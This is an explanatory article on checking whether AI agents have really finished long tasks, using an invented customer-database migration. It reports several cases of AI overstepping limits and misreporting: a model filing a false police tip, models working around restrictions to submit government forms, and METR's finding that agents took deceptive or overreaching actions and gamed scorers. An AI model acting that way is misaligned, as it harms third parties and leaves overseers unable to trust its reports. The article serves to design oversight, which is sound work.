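# Verifying that AI agents have completed long tasks under an approved plan

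## What does it mean to verify that a long AI task is complete?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. Agents inside AI companies already complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Nobody watches every step of a job that size, so when the agent reports that it has finished, someone has to decide whether it has.

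Verifying completion means using evidence other than the agent's own statement to determine whether the task is done. This requires a description of "done" written before the work began and an observation of what the agent worked on.

We use one invented example throughout. A company wants to move 1,200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It gives the job to an agent, with a manager-approved plan that divides the work into 40 small pieces. The agent works through them over several days.

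### How an agent works, and what makes it stop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. The two then go round a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model answers with text, which may contain a tool call, for instance a query that counts the customers in the old database.
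3. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the record.
4. The scaffold returns to the first step.

The *trace* is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, in order. The model writes the messages itself, so they deserve less trust than the tool results, which come from outside the model. But the tool results cover only what the agent asked about.

In most scaffolds, the loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool or calls a special tool to submit the work. So the model usually decides when to stop, within limits that people set. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tests limit how long an agent can run and how many tokens (the word fragments developers count to measure how much a model reads and writes) it can use. A person can also interrupt the loop, or the software can crash. None of these stopping conditions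 includes a check of customer records. A developer can add one that keeps the loop running until the database passes a test, but somebody has to write that test.

### How long the tasks are

The best-known measure of task length is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. (For some of the tasks it has only an estimate of the human time.) Agents then attempt the same tasks, with six independent runs at each. For every agent METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses one half. The curve has the form

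p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and k a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which proposed the measure, estimated around 110 minutes for leading models of the time. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, and the model completed some tasks that take humans roughly 16 hours, the upper end of the test's range.

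These last figures are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the lower estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She explained that the test has few very long tasks, that the human times for those are more often guesses, and that the newest models solve so much of the test that few tasks remain to distinguish them.

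METR has since rebuilt the measurement, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, describes the new version. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag behind on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

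An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it fails as often as it succeeds. The failures are not spread evenly across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The manager who wants a database moved does not know which of these groups her task belongs to.

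Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon considerably. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the two figures fit the curve above with k = 1, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. This last figure is only a calculation from the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Still, the calculation gives some support to Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a graph with a 50% bar does not address reliability at all.

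The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, but that figure is running time and isn't directly comparable to a horizon. The several days of the database job are also running time, and the agent might spend a fair part of them waiting for data to copy.

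It is unclear how far results on METR's tasks carry over to a company's own work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reproduces METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. One difference is that few of METR's tasks are "punishing", so a single mistake seldom ruins everything. A single mistake is more likely to do so when an agent is working on a database.

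Figures from inside companies are accordingly lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI number upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments.

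Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the system would need less time for the same work, so a "two-hour task" inside OpenAI may be harder than one of METR's. But part of the gap is surely real, and that part matters for verification. A METR task comes with a way to tell whether it is complete, because METR built a scorer along with the task. METR also searches the runs for agents that exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review what it finds. A company moving its customer records has no scorer or reviewers until it arranges for them.

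### Stopping, claiming, passing and accepting

Suppose the agent stops on the fourth day. People will say the migration is finished, and they could mean any of four things.

| Event | In the migration | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | The loop ends and no more tool calls follow | Whether the agent finished, gave up or ran out of budget |
| The agent claims completion | It writes that all customer records are in the new database | Whether they are |
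| A check passes | A query finds the same number of customers in both databases | Anything the query does not look at, such as whether the addresses are right |
| A person accepts the work | The manager records that the migration is complete | What she looked at before she decided |

An agent can stop working, claim that work is done, pass a check, or have its work accepted without the other three happening. An agent that hits its token limit stops without claiming anything, while one that reports the twelfth piece of work done and starts on the thirteenth makes a claim without stopping. A count that the company runs every night may pass before the agent reports anything, and a busy manager can accept the whole job because of a cheerful closing message.

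A *completion claim* is an agent's statement that some or all of the work is done. It is a *false completion claim* if the trace, or the state of the system the agent worked on, contradicts it, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. An agent that misread a tool result and one that made the result up have both made a false claim, and the work is missing in both cases. An *undisclosed gap* is missing work that the agent's report neither admits nor explicitly denies. How often agents make false claims has to be measured, but METR's *Progress Report* gives reason to check for them. It reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to. Milder failures also matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work on these tasks can look complete but contain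 mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

In the example, the agent's work is checked against the *approved plan*, a written hierarchy of *subtasks*, with limits on what the agent may do, that a person has accepted before work begins. The migration has 40 *lowest-level subtasks*, which the plan does not divide further. For each one, the plan sets one or more *acceptance criteria*, conditions that someone or something must observe to be true before the subtask counts as done. "The new database holds every customer number that the old one holds" is an acceptance criterion because a query can show it to be false, whereas "Load the customer records" is an instruction.

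An *independent check* is a test of the work that the agent cannot alter and whose result does not depend on what the agent says. A query qualifies if the company's own staff write it and run it from an account the agent can't access, but not if the agent writes it, runs it and reports the answer, even honestly. An *AI checker* is a separate model, or a separate session of the same model, that judges whether work is complete. It may or may not be an independent check. If it reads only the agent's summary, it isn't one, because its judgment depends entirely on what the agent says.

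*Sign-off* means that a named person has accepted a piece of work as complete, has put that decision on record, and is accountable for it. A test result alone is not sign-off, because it doesn't make anyone accountable for accepting the work.

### How 18,400 customers can go missing

The old database never insisted on an email address. The new one does, and 18,400 of the 1,200,000 customers have none on file.

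When the agent reaches the subtask of loading the customer records, it exports them to a file and runs an import tool. The tool is set to skip any record that breaks a rule of the new database, copy it to a file of rejects and carry on. This setting is often sensible, because otherwise one bad record would halt the whole import. When it finishes, the tool prints that it has processed 1,200,000 records and returns the code for "no fatal error". The agent checks that 1,200,000 matches the number of records in the export and reports that it has migrated all 1,200,000 customers, although the new database holds only 1,181,600.

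The agent's claim is false because it doesn't match the state of the new database, though nobody lied. The agent checked how many records the tool had read, but the company cares how many the database kept. If the agent had written only that the import ran to the end without a fatal error, the statement would have been true, but the 18,400 missing customers would have been an undisclosed gap.

Someone who read the trace closely might notice that the import tool had created a file of rejects, but counting the customers in both databases would reveal the shortfall in seconds, without the trace. The count should happen before the last of the 40 subtasks, which deletes the old database, the only one that holds all 1,200,000 customers. The plan can put a *checkpoint* before that step, a point where work stops until a check has passed or a person has decided. The checkpoint would keep the agent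 from deleting the old database until someone has accounted for the missing customers.

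## How is a long task divided into subtasks that a person can approve?

The plan for the database job begins with the goal of having every customer record in the new database and the company's software reading it there. Someone, often the agent itself, splits that goal into stages and each stage into subtasks. Suppose the plan has five stages and 40 subtasks: surveying the old database (6 subtasks), building the new one (8), loading the records (12), switching the company's applications to the new database (9) and retiring the old one (5).

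A manager can't do much with a list of 40 titles. "Load the customer records" leaves open what the agent starts from, what it has to deliver and how anyone will know that it has. Each lowest-level subtask therefore needs five entries:

- its dependencies, meaning the subtasks that have to pass before it can start;
- its inputs, such as a copy of the old customer table;
- its output, the thing that exists afterwards and didn't before;
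- its acceptance criteria;
- the method of checking, including who runs the check and from which account.

The criteria and the method of checking are separate entries because people can check a good criterion badly, for instance by relying on a query that the agent wrote and ran. The two entries also have to match. If the criterion covers every customer but the company's script counts only the active ones, the agent and the script are using different definitions of "done". *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a way to rule out such a mismatch. In its design for a simulated robot, software uses the same formulas to build both the agent's work order and the program that scores the agent.

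Dependencies show which subtasks can run in parallel. The agent can load products and customers at the same time, but it has to load orders after customers because each order refers to a customer. Dependencies also show which finished work to reopen if something changes later.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) describes a similar structure for coding agents, with four parts: the task, the agent's authority, the package of work and evidence it returns, and the review of that package. The task part includes "non-goals", which are worth adopting. For example, an agent that corrects misspelt street names while moving them has probably improved the data, but nobody can now check the copy by comparing it with the original. Such a contract is usually only implicit in the prompt, the permission settings and the reviewers' habits.

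### When to stop dividing

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind describe a rule they call *contract-first decomposition*, which lets a person or agent hand over a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the planner keeps dividing the subtask until every piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. As *DelegateEval* (2026) notes, the planner then has to decide in advance how to demonstrate completion, as well as how to do the work.

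In the migration, "move the company to the new database" is too big a subtask because no single observation would show that it was done. "Load the records" is still too big, because customers, orders and invoices can each fail differently. "Load the customer records" is about right, because comparing two tables is quick and leaves little room for dispute. The planner should stop dividing there. Loading the customers in 1,200 subtasks of a thousand each would give the manager almost no more information, and asking her to approve each one would do harm. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive verification requests too often end up approving them without real scrutiny. They also propose a threshold below which a task is too short, predictable and unimportant to be worth the overhead of a contract.

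Older methods of dividing large jobs use other criteria for when to stop. The *work breakdown structure*, which American defence and space programmes developed in the late 1950s and the 1960s, is a tree of deliverables in which the parts under each item must add up to exactly that item. Managers stop dividing when they can estimate the cost and duration of a piece and put someone in charge of it. In AI, planning programs of the 1970s introduced what researchers now call *hierarchical task networks*. Such a program uses stored recipes to replace each abstract task with smaller ones, until it has only actions that a machine can carry out directly. Neither stopping point guarantees that anyone can tell whether a piece is done. For example, a manager can budget two weeks for "improve data quality", and a robot can turn a screw without a sensor to detect whether it is tight.

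Two methods proposed in 2018 aim to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. In *iterated amplification*, from Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and developers train the next model on the combined answers. *Recursive reward modelling*, from Jan Leike and colleagues, splits the evaluation instead, with agents already trained on easier tasks helping a person to evaluate work on a harder one. Similarly, a planner who can't divide the work any further may still be able to divide the check. For example, to check whether a new database is secure, one person can list who has access to it while another tries to connect from outside.

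All of this assumes that hard judgments can be divided into easier ones. Tomašev and colleagues present a framework, not an experiment, so they have no figures on how often this is possible in real work.

### When no check exists

Some conditions can't be checked, however finely the planner divides them. Before the agent deletes the old database, the manager would like to know that nobody will ever need anything that exists only there, but no query can establish that. She can instead make a mistake recoverable by keeping a sealed backup for a year. The subtask then becomes "delete the old database and keep a backup that works", and anyone can test whether a backup works. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility and verifiability as separate properties of a task, which is helpful here because a planner can sometimes make a subtask more reversible even when nobody can verify it.

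A program can't settle matters of taste, such as whether the company's letter to customers about the change is friendly and clear. The entry under "method of checking" should therefore be that the manager reads the letter. If there were hundreds of letters, she might write criteria that stand in for her taste. Prithvi Rajasekaran, in an engineering post for Anthropic, did this for web design. Rajasekaran had one agent score another's pages on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and gave it worked examples of how to score. The pages were better than without the criteria, even before the first round of feedback. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, although scores generally rose as the run went on. The wording of the criteria also had unintended effects. For example, a phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards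 one particular look. Such criteria are therefore useful for raising the general standard, but a person still has to look at the result.

If neither a backup nor a stand-in will do, the remaining options are expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more trusted agent or labour-intensive oversight, and they would have the planner assign some subtasks to people from the start. A plan that gives 37 subtasks to the agent and three to the staff is acceptable.

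### What the agent may do along the way

Acceptance criteria cover the result but don't limit what else the agent does while it works. An incident in Philadelphia shows why a plan needs such limits.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages had a tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page described no suspect. The police later found the tip marked as spam in their records, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it.

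Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from buying anything, opening an account, signing in to one, giving out personal details and making "destructive" submissions, according to the company's report, which The Pulse of NH quotes in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. These instructions didn't rule out submitting a form. One could argue that a false witness statement is destructive, but then the limit depends on how the model interprets that word.

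The model had completed its assignment as written. It had invented an example task and carried it out, so it would have passed a check for completion.

An agent given only a list of prohibitions may do anything the list's author forgot to prohibit. If it has a list of permitted actions instead, it must ask before doing anything else, so an oversight leads to an unnecessary question for the manager rather than a false report to the police. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, likewise concludes in PhillyVoice that people should tell agents what they may do, not just what they may not do.

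This is hard to apply to an agent that browses the open web, because it will meet thousands of situations that nobody listed. If it stops at each one, its users will soon widen the list to allow anything. A workable compromise is to let the agent read freely within some area and to list individually the actions that change, send, buy or delete something. The problem is much smaller for the migration, where the agent needs only two databases, an import tool and a folder to work in.

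Even a good list of permissions is only text that the model reads, and the model may not follow it. The Los Angeles Times also reports a separate case from the same Anthropic disclosure, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The most important limits should therefore be enforced through access rights. Tomašev and colleagues recommend narrow permissions (read-only access to certain rows, for example) that, where the stakes are high, last only as long as the subtask. If the agent passes work to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that work requires. In the migration, the agent's account can read the old database from the beginning but can't delete it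 until the fortieth subtask.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the parties write the limits as a formal contract and the agent must prove that each action respects it before acting. This spares a person from approving every action, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. But the proof only shows that an action follows the contract, so it can't catch a problem the contract fails to rule out. A formal version of the five prohibitions from Philadelphia might have allowed the tip, even with a valid proof.

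Companies that build models also set defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has a section on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. Other parts of the document illustrate what can go wrong without an agreed scope. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The spec warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse, and that the assistant should take extra care with them. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it expects a model with incomplete instructions to fill in the details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the spec that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

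A manager shouldn't rely on these defaults alone, since OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec. The defaults also can't include her budget or the hours when her customers shop. Her plan has to specify how much the agent may spend, when it must pause, and when it must end, whatever state the work is in. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to exceed their budgets frequently because the cost of work in a complex setting is hard to estimate, so the plan should also cover what happens at the limit. An agent that runs out of money halfway through an import leaves a half-filled table, so it is better to have it pause between batches at 80% of the budget and ask her how to proceed.

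### Changing the plan after approval

A plan for several days of work will need changes. Tomašev and colleagues consider fixed plans inadequate for long or uncertain tasks, and they list events that should prompt a revision. The client may change the goal, a service the work relies on may break down, or more urgent work may arrive. Problems can also arise within the task, such as when an intermediate result fails its check or the agent overspends or stops responding. The response can range from changing a setting to dividing the whole task again, depending mostly on whether the failure can be reversed. The system can automatically reassign a failed subtask if it is reversible, but if the failure is irreversible and serious, the system must stop the work or refer it to a person.

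If the agent can redo the whole division on its own, it can end up following a plan the manager never approved. It is reasonable to let the agent change how it carries out a subtask, such as the size of its batches or the order in which it loads them. Changes to the goal, the criteria, the checks, the dependencies or the limits need the manager's decision. This matters most when the agent's work has just failed a criterion, because loosening the criterion is the easiest way to pass it.

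How the manager communicates a change also matters, because under OpenAI's spec a later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. If she writes on the third day, "Just get the customers in by tonight," a model that follows the spec could reasonably conclude that she has dropped the criteria she approved on the first day. A note in the old database that reads "safe to delete" would not change the plan, because the spec gives tool results no authority by default.

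Every amendment should be a new version of the written plan, with a date and a name. The plan should be in a file and not only in the conversation. The spec mentions that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, prioritising the newest and most relevant messages, and that users may not know which parts the model can still access. In a job of several days, the approved plan is among the oldest messages, so it may be cut.

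### How Anthropic's long-running agents do it

Anthropic has published two designs that apply much of this to software projects, but no person approves the acceptance criteria in either design.

The November 2025 design addressed a memory problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a long project exceeds that limit. If the scaffold then starts a fresh session, the new session has no record of the old one. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted in InfoQ (2026), calls this "amnesia". According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, it led to incomplete features, duplicated work and projects that ended prematurely.

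Anthropic's solution was to write the plan down before any coding began. AI Engineer (2026) describes an "initializer" agent that turns a request, such as building a clone of the messaging program Slack, into a set of files. One file lists the features and whether each one passes. A coding agent then works through the list session by session and keeps a progress file for the agent in the next session. The feature list is in JSON, a rigid data format, because models are less likely to improperly rewrite JSON than ordinary prose.

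The list makes it harder for an agent to forget what remains. But the agent that builds a feature also sets its flag, so the flag records only the agent's own claim that the feature is complete.

Rajasekaran's design separates the two roles. It has three agents:

1. The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. The *generator* builds the software in "sprints", taking one feature at a time.
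3. The *evaluator* opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what Anthropic calls a *sprint contract*. Only then does the generator write code. After the sprint, the evaluator tests the program against the contract and grades the sprint on several scales, each with a minimum score. If any score is below its minimum, the sprint fails and the evaluator sends it back with a list of faults.

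The planner deliberately leaves out technical detail. Rajasekaran feared that a mistake in that detail would spread through everything built on it, and preferred to specify the deliverables and let the agents decide how to produce them. That is good advice for most subtasks, but not for steps like deleting a database, where the manager worries about how the agent does it.

In one trial, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor, character behaviours and a play mode. The planner specified 16 features across ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked right, but characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced one in which Rajasekaran could play a game until a wall too high to jump blocked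 the way. Their version cost more than 20 times as much. The trial is thin evidence that the contracts made the difference, because it compared only one program from each set-up, the judge had designed one of the set-ups, and the three-agent version also had a planner and a tester.

It is worth asking where a manager would have fitted in. The planner added sound effects, music, AI-assisted design tools and shareable links, none of which was in the request, because Rajasekaran had told it to be ambitious. Someone who had to pay for the program and maintain it might have crossed out half of that, and the specification is the cheapest place to do so. The contracts would have been harder for her. If every sprint had as many criteria as the third, there would be 270 to read. She would do better to read the specification, the limits and the criteria for any step that nobody can undo, and leave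 the rest to whoever runs the checks. (Whether people's edits to plans improve the results is a question for user studies.)

Rajasekaran dropped the sprints when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, because the new model could stay on course without them. The evaluator instead tested after the generator had finished a complete build. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and $124. The evaluator still found important gaps. For example, the button for recording audio switched on and off, but nothing captured sound from the microphone.

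Contract-first decomposition is still needed as models improve, because the people and programs that check the work can only check certain things. A better agent doesn't make "move the company to the new database" any easier to observe. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. That seems right for the sprints, since their purpose was to keep the model coherent. A test at the end is also fine for a music program, where the generator can go back and add the missing microphone, but after the fortieth subtask of the migration there is no earlier state to return to.

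### Part of the database plan

Here are three of the 40 subtasks as the manager might approve them. The company's data team runs the checks from accounts that the agent can't use.

| | 4. Find records that break the new rules | 17. Load the customer records | 40. Delete the old database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on | 2 (list the fields in the old database) | 4, and 9 (create the customer table) | 1 to 39 |
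| Inputs | Old customer table; design of the new database | A copy of the old customer table from midnight on Saturday | A sealed backup; the manager's written decision |
| Output | A file with each problem customer's number and the rule the record breaks | A full customer table in the new database | No old database; a backup that works |
| Acceptance criteria | The file lists every customer whose record breaks a rule, and no others | (a) The copy and the new table hold the same customer numbers. (b) Every name, postal address and email address is identical in both. (c) No other table has changed | Before deletion: the restored backup matches the old database, and no application has used the old database for 24 hours. After deletion: the server no longer holds the old database |
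| Method of checking | The data team runs its own query for each rule and compares the results with the file | The data team's script compares all 1,200,000 records and the state of the other tables | The data team restores the backup on a spare server and reads the access log; afterwards it inspects the old server |
| The agent may | Read the old database; write to its own folder | Read the copy; write to the new customer table | Delete the old database, within one hour of the manager's decision |

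Some limits apply to the whole job. The agent may take only the actions permitted in the last row of each subtask, so it may not, for example, write to customers. It may spend up to $600 and pauses when it has spent $480. It also pauses before subtask 40, after two failed checks on the same subtask, and whenever it needs an action that the plan doesn't permit. Its access to both databases expires after six days.

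In subtask 17, criterion (c) checks for damage elsewhere. According to *DelegateEval*, AppWorld, a set of test tasks for agents, takes the same approach by checking both whether an agent has completed a task and whether it has caused unintended changes.

Criterion (b) is there because 18,400 customers have no email address. Subtask 4 finds them on the first day, before the import tool could skip them, but the new database requires an address, so the agent can't load their records unchanged. If the agent invented an address for each of them, the import would succeed, all 1,200,000 customer numbers would match, and criterion (a) would pass. Criterion (b) would fail because the new table would have addresses in fields that are empty in the old one.

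No permitted action solves the problem, so the agent pauses and asks the manager. She decides that the new database should accept customers without an email address and issues version 2 of the plan with that change. The change affects subtask 9, which creates the customer table. If the agent has already completed subtask 9, it reopens, along with every finished subtask that depends on it. The dependencies show which subtasks to reopen, but not whether the company's invoicing software will crash on an empty email field, because that problem comes from how two subtasks interact. The manager adds a criterion for it to the stage that switches the applications over.

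## Does a person's approval of the plan improve the result?

A person who reviews a plan improves the result only if the plan contains a mistake, she notices it, and her correction doesn't make the result worse. User studies suggest that people often miss the mistake and that some of their corrections make the result worse.

The manager of the database migration knows what the company wants, so she can notice certain mistakes by reading the agent's draft. If the draft covers only customers who bought something in the past year, she can see that the agent has misread the goal. She can also spot a missing stage. For example, the draft might schedule the copy of the customer table for midnight on Saturday, with no subtask for customers who register after that, even though the shop is open on Sunday. She can also cross out a forbidden action, such as sending addresses to an outside company for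 correction.

Approving a plan doesn't protect a person from bad execution. "Load the customer records" is a sensible subtask even if the import tool later skips 18,400 of them. She also can't account for facts that nobody knows yet, such as 300 customers sharing a customer number with someone else.

### An experiment with 248 people

The best evidence comes from He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed an attention check or repeatedly produced poor plans. Participants worked with an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, that drafted a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six drafted plans were flawed.

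The experiment varied participants' involvement in planning and in execution separately. About half the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split the steps of a plan, and the rest had to use it unchanged. About half of each group could supervise the execution, approving or overriding each action. The table shows how often three of the tasks, and all six together, ended correctly.

| Task | No involvement | Edited the plan | Supervised execution | Did both |
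|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing made some of the currency exchanges succeed and some of the alarms fail, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. The plans got slightly worse on average. On the researchers' scale from 1 to 5, unedited plans averaged 3.8, while plans from the two groups that could edit averaged 3.6 and 3.7. Editing improved the flawed currency plan but worsened all three sound plans.

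For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan couldn't catch this error, which only people who supervised the execution had a chance to correct.

Involvement also required effort. Editing plans significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who could edit the plan were less confident in it than people who had to accept it.

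Whether review pays therefore depends on how many plans are bad to begin with. Let q be the share of plans that are flawed, f the rise in the success rate when people edit a flawed plan, and d the fall when they edit a sound one. Editing changes the overall success rate by

qf − (1 − q)d

and is worthwhile when q is greater than d/(f + d). If nobody supervises the execution, the currency task gives f = 0.10 and the alarms give d = 0.20, so editing would pay only if more than two thirds of plans were flawed. The flight-booking task, where editing lowered success from 98% to 92%, brings the threshold down to about 38%. These are rough illustrations from single tasks, but they are a warning against assuming that a second pair of eyes can only help.

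The experiment probably underestimates the value of a manager's approval. Its participants were carrying out someone else's request and knew nothing about the goal beyond what was written, whereas a manager should be most useful for noticing that the agent has misread the goal. The experiment also tested editing rather than approval, since no group could reject a plan or send it back with an objection. A manager who tells the agent what is wrong and lets it redraft might do less damage than one who rewrites the steps herself, but that would need a separate experiment.

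### Why a wrong plan can look right

The currency plan failed every time nobody edited it. Yet among the people who couldn't edit it, only 11% of those who left the execution to the agent and 20% of those who supervised it said they didn't trust the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The assistant's software turned each top-level step of the plan into exactly one action. The plan had put both transactions under one step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two would have fixed this. The tutorial had explained the format, but the flaw was easy to overlook because the plan listed both transactions, with the right amounts and in a sensible order.

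Readers tend to compare a plan with the request. Language models are very good at turning a request into tidy numbered steps, so the plan will match the request whether or not the steps will work. To judge whether they will work, the reader has to know what the tools do with them. He et al. suggest that people misplace their trust in plans because the plans look plausible. One participant told them, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

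Their data strongly support the first half of this claim, that people couldn't tell good plans from bad. In the two groups that saw only unedited plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans, the same as for the sound ones. Across all participants, the rank correlation between the quality of a plan and trust in it was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more overall, but were no better at deciding which plans to trust.

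It is still a guess that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. Testing this would require a plan that is equally wrong but looks clumsy, and the experiment had none. Some participants may have trusted everything because they had little at stake in a simulation that paid £0.05 for each good plan. Trusting a flawed plan also wasn't always a mistake. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, yet 78% of the runs without human involvement ended correctly. The currency task provides the clearest evidence because trusting its plan was always wrong.

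### People planning their own work

Two other studies let people plan more freely. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built *Cocoa*, a document editor in which a researcher and an agent draft a plan together and either can carry out each step. Sixteen computer science researchers each worked on one open question from their own projects with Cocoa and on another with an ordinary chat window. Both interfaces used the same GPT-4o agent.

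Participants' median rating of how easily they could steer the agent, on a five-point scale, was 3 with the chat window and 4 with Cocoa. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and accepted most of the others as proposed. These results describe participants' opinions and behaviour, not the quality of the resulting research. The chat window also lacked Cocoa's other features, so the study can't isolate the effect of reviewing a plan.

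How people used their plans is more informative than the ratings. Many ran one step at a time, looked at the output and then changed later steps. One preferred this because going back to fix an early step would mean rerunning everything after it. When seven of the participants used Cocoa for another week, they kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, especially strategic decisions and close reading.

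Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, shows the user a plan that she can edit directly or by message, and starts work only when she accepts it. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people use it for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets. Seven of the 12 edited plans, mostly to add preferences that the agent could not have known. Three were disappointed because the agent didn't adopt their changes.

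The same team also reports a large gain in accuracy, but it does not measure the effect of approval. They tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and had a second language model play the user. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks. A simulated user with a stronger model raised that to 42.6%, and one given background information about each task, including a human-written plan, raised it to 51.9%.

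But the simulated user did much more than approve plans. It also gave feedback on them, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied an answer if the agent had none. The well-informed user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, and if most of those answers were right, they would account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The result shows that a knowledgeable helper is useful, but not whether the manager should read the plan.

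### What better models change

These studies used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now obsolete, so their success rates are out of date. In the experiment by He and colleagues, about a third of the 717 tasks with a sound plan still failed, almost always because the model entered a wrong value or couldn't produce a valid action. Current agents should make such errors much less often.

The findings about people are more likely to last, because newer models write even more convincing plans but don't make readers better at spotting a missing step. If models also draft fewer flawed plans, q falls and general editing becomes harder to justify. Information that the agent doesn't have remains valuable, such as what the company wants, what it forbids, and whether the shop is open on Sunday. The manager should probably spend her time providing that information and leave well-written technical steps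 alone unless she knows the tools.

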